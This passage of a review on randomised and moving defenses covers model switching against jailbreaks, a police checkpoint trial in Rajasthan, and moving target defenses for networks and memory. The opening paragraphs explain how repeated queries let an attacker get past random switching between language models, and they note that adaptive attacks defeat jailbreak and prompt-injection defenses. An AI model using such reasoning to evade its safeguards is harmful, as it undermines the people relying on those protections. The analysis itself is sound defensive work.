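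Repeated attempts also weaken this defense. Suppose a system picks one of two models at random for each message, with equal probability, and a jailbreak works on only one of them. The first attempt succeeds half the time, but after five attempts the chance of at least one success is 97%. Average accuracy is a sensible payoff for a bank that uses models to read cheques, but someone seeking dangerous instructions may need only one success. For that attacker, random switching adds only one attempt on average, and AI agents can make attempts quickly.

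Random switching can even help an attacker who has only one jailbreak. If the jailbreak works only on the second model, it never succeeds against a defender who always uses the first. If the defender instead picks a model at random for each query, the attacker can keep sending the jailbreak until the second model answers.

The defender could permanently assign each user a random model, so that resending a prompt wouldn't help. But the attacker could then study that model for as long as necessary, or open new accounts until one of them got the weaker model. Blocking users after a few failed attempts would help more, provided the system detects the failures and attackers can't easily get new accounts.

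Tests of language-model defenses can also be too easy. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, which adapt to the defense, get past defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (hostile instructions in material a model reads). A fair test of random switching would therefore give the attacker every model, prompt and filter in use, the probability of each, and as many attempts as a real user could make.

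## Evidence from field trials, test networks and deployments

Most results so far come from calculations and simulations, where attackers behave as the theory assumes. The closest field test compared moving and fixed police checkpoints for drunk drivers in Rajasthan, India.

### Checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial that the Rajasthan Police ran with a team of economists. It covered 40 police stations in autumn 2010 and 183 stations, serving about 30 million people, in autumn 2011. The researchers randomly chose 147 of these 223 to run checkpoints. The other 76 carried on as usual, which meant almost no enforcement. Surveyors visited their areas on 925 nights and saw only seven checkpoints.

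Before the random assignment, each local police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. At 75 stations, police held every checkpoint at the top-ranked site and, as far as possible, on the best day of the week. At the other 72, the checkpoint moved among all three sites on random days, in a random order set by the researchers. All checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 in the evening.

In 2011, the researchers also randomly assigned each station one, two or three checkpoints a week. With three a week, a rotating station visited each site only a third as often as a fixed station did. Local officers ran the checkpoints at some stations, and special teams from the police reserve ran them at others.

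The table shows the change in night-time accidents and deaths relative to stations without checkpoints, during the campaign and the following 90 days. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All stations with checkpoints | −17% | −25% |
| Rotating checkpoints, local officers | −35% (−58% to −13%) | −36% (−75% to +4%) |
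| Fixed checkpoints, local officers | −8% (−31% to +15%) | −22% (−55% to +11%) |

The paper's abstract attributes the 17% and 25% reductions to rotating checkpoints, but its results show that these are averages over fixed and rotating stations. Rotation alone had a larger effect. Averaged over both kinds of staff, accidents fell by about 30% at rotating stations, close to the 29% in an earlier version by Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019), also called *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*.

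Rotating checkpoints were clearly better than fixed ones at preventing accidents. If the two were equally effective, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 1% of the time. For deaths the figure is 49%, so the trial doesn't provide good evidence that either strategy worked better than the other. *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs policy trials, overstates the result by attributing the fall in deaths entirely to the rotating checkpoints. The best estimate for fixed checkpoints is also a sizeable fall.

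The trial has other weaknesses. Police held only about 63% of the planned checkpoints, and their accident reports don't record whether anyone had been drinking. The trial's public registry entry, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, 2017), dates from five years after data collection ended, so it can't show which outcomes the researchers originally planned to compare. However, daytime accidents did not change significantly, as one would expect if evening checkpoints caused the fall in nighttime accidents.

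### How drivers responded

The number of drunk drivers caught at each checkpoint suggests that people learned to avoid the fixed sites. Police caught an average of about 1.3 per night. At stations with fixed checkpoints, each additional checkpoint per week reduced the number caught per night by about 0.5, and each week that passed reduced it by another 0.1. At stations with rotating checkpoints, neither made much difference. Rotating checkpoints caught about 10% more drunk drivers per night overall, even though they spent two thirds of their time at sites the police chiefs considered worse. The 10% difference could be due to chance.

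After the campaign, police held one last checkpoint at the second-best site, which fixed stations had never used. Police at fixed stations caught about 32% fewer drunk drivers there than police at stations with no earlier checkpoints, although this estimate is also uncertain. Police at rotating stations caught 63% fewer. If drivers had simply switched from the first road to the second, police at fixed stations should have caught more than those at stations with no earlier checkpoints.

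Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which drivers repeatedly choose between three roads and staying at home, and learn about a road only by using it. The model's estimates imply that drivers who knew a campaign was under way, but had no experience of the roads, expected to meet a checkpoint 14.5% of the time on the first road, 11.9% on the second and 6.2% on the third. A driver stopped on the first road would therefore avoid the second as well, but might try the third. This explanation fits the data, but surveyors did not count drivers on the third road at fixed stations, so nobody directly observed drivers moving there.

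### The best policy in simulation

The researchers then used the model to look for the best way to spend 20 checkpoints per station over up to 120 days.

| What drivers believe at the start | Police announce the campaign | Best length | Share of checkpoints on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
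| Correct beliefs about the policy | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct beliefs about the policy | Yes | Over 22 days | Anything from 5% to 95% | 100% |

In Rajasthan, drivers expected any campaign to be short and rarely to reach the third road, so the police would have needed a long time to convince them otherwise. Where drivers already know the policy, most of them will learn that it has started from a short burst of checkpoints on the busiest road. The police should still hold a tenth of the checkpoints on other roads, because drivers would otherwise know that those roads had none.

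The last row is the closest to commitment in a security game, because drivers know both the probabilities and that the campaign has begun. It implies that a small chance of a checkpoint on every road would stop drunk driving completely. This result depends on how much drivers dislike meeting the police, estimated at 72,130 units with a standard error of 63,014. That estimate is too imprecise to give the 100% figure much weight.

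The recommended share of checkpoints on the main road has also changed as the researchers revised their analysis. It was half in the registry entry, 35% over 82 days in Duflo and colleagues' version, and 40% over 100 days in the 2024 version. In all three versions, at least half of the checkpoints should be away from the busiest road when drivers are new to enforcement.

### From drunk drivers to determined attackers

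Like attackers in a security game, drunk drivers look for unprotected places and change their plans when they find protection. The trial is good evidence that fixed protection loses value as people learn about it. The drivers seem to have learned mostly from their own encounters, because the number of drivers caught did not drop sharply just after each checkpoint, as it should have if they had warned one another. An attacker who deliberately watched the roads could locate a fixed checkpoint much sooner.

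It is less clear how much of the benefit came from randomness, because the rotating stations used more sites than the fixed ones, as well as random days and an unpredictable order. A third group with a published rotation would have separated the value of covering more roads from that of surprise. In the two-target game, a known rotation is worse than never moving, but drunk drivers might not have followed a timetable closely enough to exploit it.

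Rotating checkpoints might also fail to deter a more determined attacker. Even at a rotating station with three checkpoints a week, each site had one on only about one night in seven. That can keep someone from driving home drunk when they could stay in instead, but a smuggler with a valuable cargo might accept a six in seven chance of getting through.

### Airports, flights and harbors

The evidence for the security-game schedules deployed at Los Angeles airport, on US flights and in the port of Boston comes mainly from simulations and expert judgement. Successful attacks are the outcome that matters most, but they are too rare to measure a schedule's effect on them. If an airport averaged one attack every 20 years and a new schedule halved that rate, the chance of ten years without an attack would rise from 61% to 78%. Ten years without an attack would be likely either way, so it would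 be weak evidence that the schedule worked.

Simulations assume the attacker's payoffs and behavior. They can show that a program solves its game correctly and how much it loses if some assumptions are wrong, but they cannot show how real attackers would respond.

Shieh and colleagues also compared the Coast Guard's patrols in Boston before and after it adopted PROTECT, and reported the views of a team that assessed the patrols from an attacker's perspective. The team judged that deterrence had improved. Expert opinion about a real deployment is more informative than a simulation alone, but these experts did not have to decide whether to risk their lives or freedom, as real attackers would.

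### An attack on a test network

In *Analysis of Concurrent Moving Target Defenses* (Connell, Pham and Philip, 2018), an automated attacker tried to break into a web server at George Mason University. It scanned the network for machines with a promising operating system, checked which web server program each was running, and launched an attack that worked only against an old version of Apache. The sequence took 28 seconds on average.

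The researchers tested two moving defenses, both with memoryless timing. One switched at random among Apache and two other web server programs that did not have the flaw, and the other changed the machine's network address. An attack usually failed if the program or address changed while it was under way. The table gives the share of 500 attacks that succeeded at each setting, and the availability, or share of time an ordinary user could reach the server.

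| Average time between changes | Attacks succeed when the program changes | Availability | Attacks succeed when the address changes | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 120 seconds | 20.6% | 99.7% | 78.0% | 91.6% |
| 60 seconds | 18.8% | 98.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| 30 seconds | 15.2% | 98.1% | 39.6% | 74.3% |
| 20 seconds | 11.8% | 96.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

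Changing the program looks far better on both counts, but much of its advantage comes from the comparison. The server that never changed always ran the vulnerable program. A defender who picked one of the three programs at random and kept it would already have stopped two thirds of these attacks, and one who always ran a program without the flaw would have stopped all of them. Connell and colleagues recognise that most of the fall came from diversity. Their formula makes it possible to separate the two effects:

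$$\text{chance of success} = e^{-T/\mu} \times \frac{s_v}{s} \times A.$$

Here $T$ is the attack time, $\mu$ is the average time between changes, $s_v/s$ is the share of configurations with the flaw, and $A$ is the availability. When the configuration changes every 120 seconds, diversity multiplies the attacker's chance by 1/3 and movement by 0.79. When it changes every 20 seconds, movement multiplies the chance by 0.25 and so reduces it more than diversity does.

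The difference in availability comes from how long each change takes. Switching programs took 0.6 seconds, while changing the address and reconnecting took 9.6 seconds. The simulated user made only short, separate requests, so an address change would probably be more disruptive for someone in the middle of a long download or a video call.

Running both defenses reduced the attacker's success rate to 2.2% at the fastest settings, with the server available 68% of the time. Their combined effect on availability was hard to predict. With an address change every 120 seconds, availability fell from 91% to 69% as the interval between program changes was shortened from 120 seconds to 30, then returned to 91% at 20 seconds. The formula had predicted about 90% throughout. The researchers suspect that the defenses interfered with each other, because one had to wait while the other was making a change.

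### One machine or six

The researchers then put six machines on the network, and the ranking of the two defenses reversed. With changes every 30 seconds, the attacker broke into at least one machine in 84% of trials when the defense changed programs, but in only 29% when it changed addresses.

Diversity helps less here because each machine picks its program independently. The chance that at least one of six is running the vulnerable program is $1 - (2/3)^6$, or 91%. The attacker also checks each machine's program just before attacking it, so that information is current. The addresses, by contrast, come from the first scan of the whole network, and many are out of date by the time the attacker reaches the later machines.

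Connell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that address changes were not worthwhile. They scored each setting on security and availability, giving availability three quarters of the weight. Changing programs every 30 seconds and never changing addresses scored best. But they based the scores on the tests with one machine. A company that could be ruined by a single break-in on any of its machines might reasonably prefer to change addresses.

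Each trial also ended after one attack on each suitable machine. Even against a single server that changes programs every 20 seconds, an attacker who made ten attempts spaced well apart would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

Researchers have used other test networks to measure how much moving defenses hinder users' work. In *Automated Effectiveness Evaluation of Moving Target Defenses*, Taylor, Zaffarano and colleagues (2016) tested two moving network defenses against an attack that spreads through a network and steals data. They found that the defenses differed both in their benefits and in how much they hindered users, so results for one can't be assumed to apply to the other.

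### Coverage, unpredictability and timeliness

It is often easier to explain why a moving defense fails than how well it will work. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research centre, set out three requirements for a moving defense in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014). They divide everything an attacker could use into a part $D$ that moves and a part $S$ that stays still.

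**Coverage** here, unlike in a security game, means that an attacker can't use the still part of a system to get in or to learn about the moving part. The second condition is $I(D;S) = 0$, where $I$ measures how much the still part $S$ reveals about the moving part $D$. In 2014, memory layout randomisation on Linux often lacked this coverage. It moved a program's libraries and working memory, but left the main program at a fixed address unless its developers had prepared it to be moved. Attackers could build an attack entirely from the code that stayed still.

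**Unpredictability** requires $D$ to have high entropy, with enough possible outcomes to make guessing impractical. On 64-bit Linux, the libraries had $2^{28}$ possible positions, but the heap, an area where programs store data, had only $2^{13}$, or 8,192. At 150 guesses per second, the speed of the attack on PaX, trying every position would take about three weeks for the libraries and less than a minute for the heap.

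**Timeliness** requires the system to move after attackers have observed it and before they can use what they learned. One proposed defense gave each user a slightly different version of a program, but replaced it only when the user downloaded an update. An attacker who studied one user's version could exploit it until that user updated, however many versions existed.

For a defense to be timely, Hobson and colleagues require that an attacker whose attack takes time $T$ learn nothing from past observations about the moving part's state $T$ from now. A fresh random draw within that time meets this standard, but most Markov strategies don't, even where uneven switching costs make them the best choice. The definition describes perfect security and leaves out the cost of achieving it, which they discuss separately.

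The three requirements also explain why address changes may work less well in practice than on the test network. Most users reach a server by its name, which a public directory called the domain name system translates into the current address. Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016) point out in *Moving Target Techniques* that an attacker who can use the same directory can find the server after every move. The attacker at George Mason scanned for addresses instead of looking them up.

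Information can also leak through timing. Okhravi and colleagues report experiments in which an attacker used a program's response times to work out what was in its memory. For the main system library on Linux, a single measurement was enough to narrow down 45% of the functions to ten or fewer candidates each.

### When moving reduces security

Moving a system can make it easier to attack than if it had never moved. Okhravi and colleagues give the example of an application that moves between Linux, Windows and Mac computers. An attacker who can break into only the Windows version can wait for the application to move there and then steal a file, which may take only a few minutes. Moving helps if the attacker needs to disrupt the application for days without a break, because the attacker must then be able to break into the other platforms as well.

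At Sandia National Laboratories, another US research centre, Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, turned this into a formula for an attacker who wants to stay in a system for some time. The chance of success is

$$\big(1 - (1-e)^{o}\big)(1-p)^{i}, \qquad i = \frac{c}{h} \cdot \frac{o}{2}.$$

Here $o$ is the number of configurations and $e$ is the chance that the attacker has a way into any given one. The operation lasts $c$ hours and the system moves every $h$ hours. Each move removes the attacker, who then has to break in again. The attacker has to break in $i$ times in total, with a chance $p$ of being detected each time.

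Suppose the operation lasts 8 hours, the system moves every hour, $e$ is 10% and $p$ is 2%. The formula then gives:

| Configurations | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 (no moving defense) | 9% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 29 | 9% |
| 50 | 2% |

Adding configurations helps the attacker at first, because at least one of them is more likely to have a usable flaw. The defender does worst with eight configurations and needs 29 to do better than with one.

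Anderson and Mitchell checked the formula against a second mathematical model, which gave almost identical results. But the second model uses the same assumptions, so the agreement shows only that they did the calculation correctly. One doubtful assumption is that the attacker needs more break-ins when there are more configurations, because the wait for a vulnerable one is longer. Waiting takes time, but it doesn't require extra break-ins. An attacker who needs eight separate hours inside the system has to break in eight times, however many configurations there are. On that view, the attacker's chance of success keeps rising towards 85% as the defender adds configurations, so no number of configurations is safe.

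The warning about small numbers of configurations is therefore more convincing than the reassurance about large numbers. A defender should add a configuration only if it is itself hard to attack or if attackers need to control several configurations to succeed.

### Why few techniques spread

Despite more than ten years of research, few moving target defenses were in wide use by 2016. The main exception was memory layout randomisation, which was built into Windows, Linux, Android and Apple's operating systems. Another Sandia paper from that year, *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, suggests that most of the others disrupted users and administrators as well as attackers, and that the extra security was not worth the disruption.

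The paper represents this with diagrams of what each person needs to reach a goal. An attacker who wants to take over a program by overfilling part of its memory needs to know where certain things are stored. An ordinary user needs the program to run but doesn't need to know its memory addresses. Changing these addresses therefore blocks the attacker with little overhead for the user, which the paper estimates at less than 1%. But attackers and users both depend on a network address, so changing it interrupts connections for everyone.

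This fits the results from George Mason, where users hardly noticed when the web server program changed but lost access to the server for almost ten seconds whenever its address changed. It also fits the survey in which experts rated memory layout randomisation among the best techniques on cost and effectiveness.

Disruption is probably only part of the explanation. Okhravi and colleagues describe other obstacles that have little to do with users. Moving a running application between operating systems means transferring its open files and network connections without losing anything, which requires complicated software that can have flaws of its own. Producing new versions of a program usually requires its source code, which companies seldom have for software they buy. Many network techniques also lack a clear account of which attacks they are meant to stop, so a manager can't tell whether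 they are worth paying for. Memory layout randomisation avoids most of these problems because operating system makers can include it once for everyone, and most users never have to know it is there.
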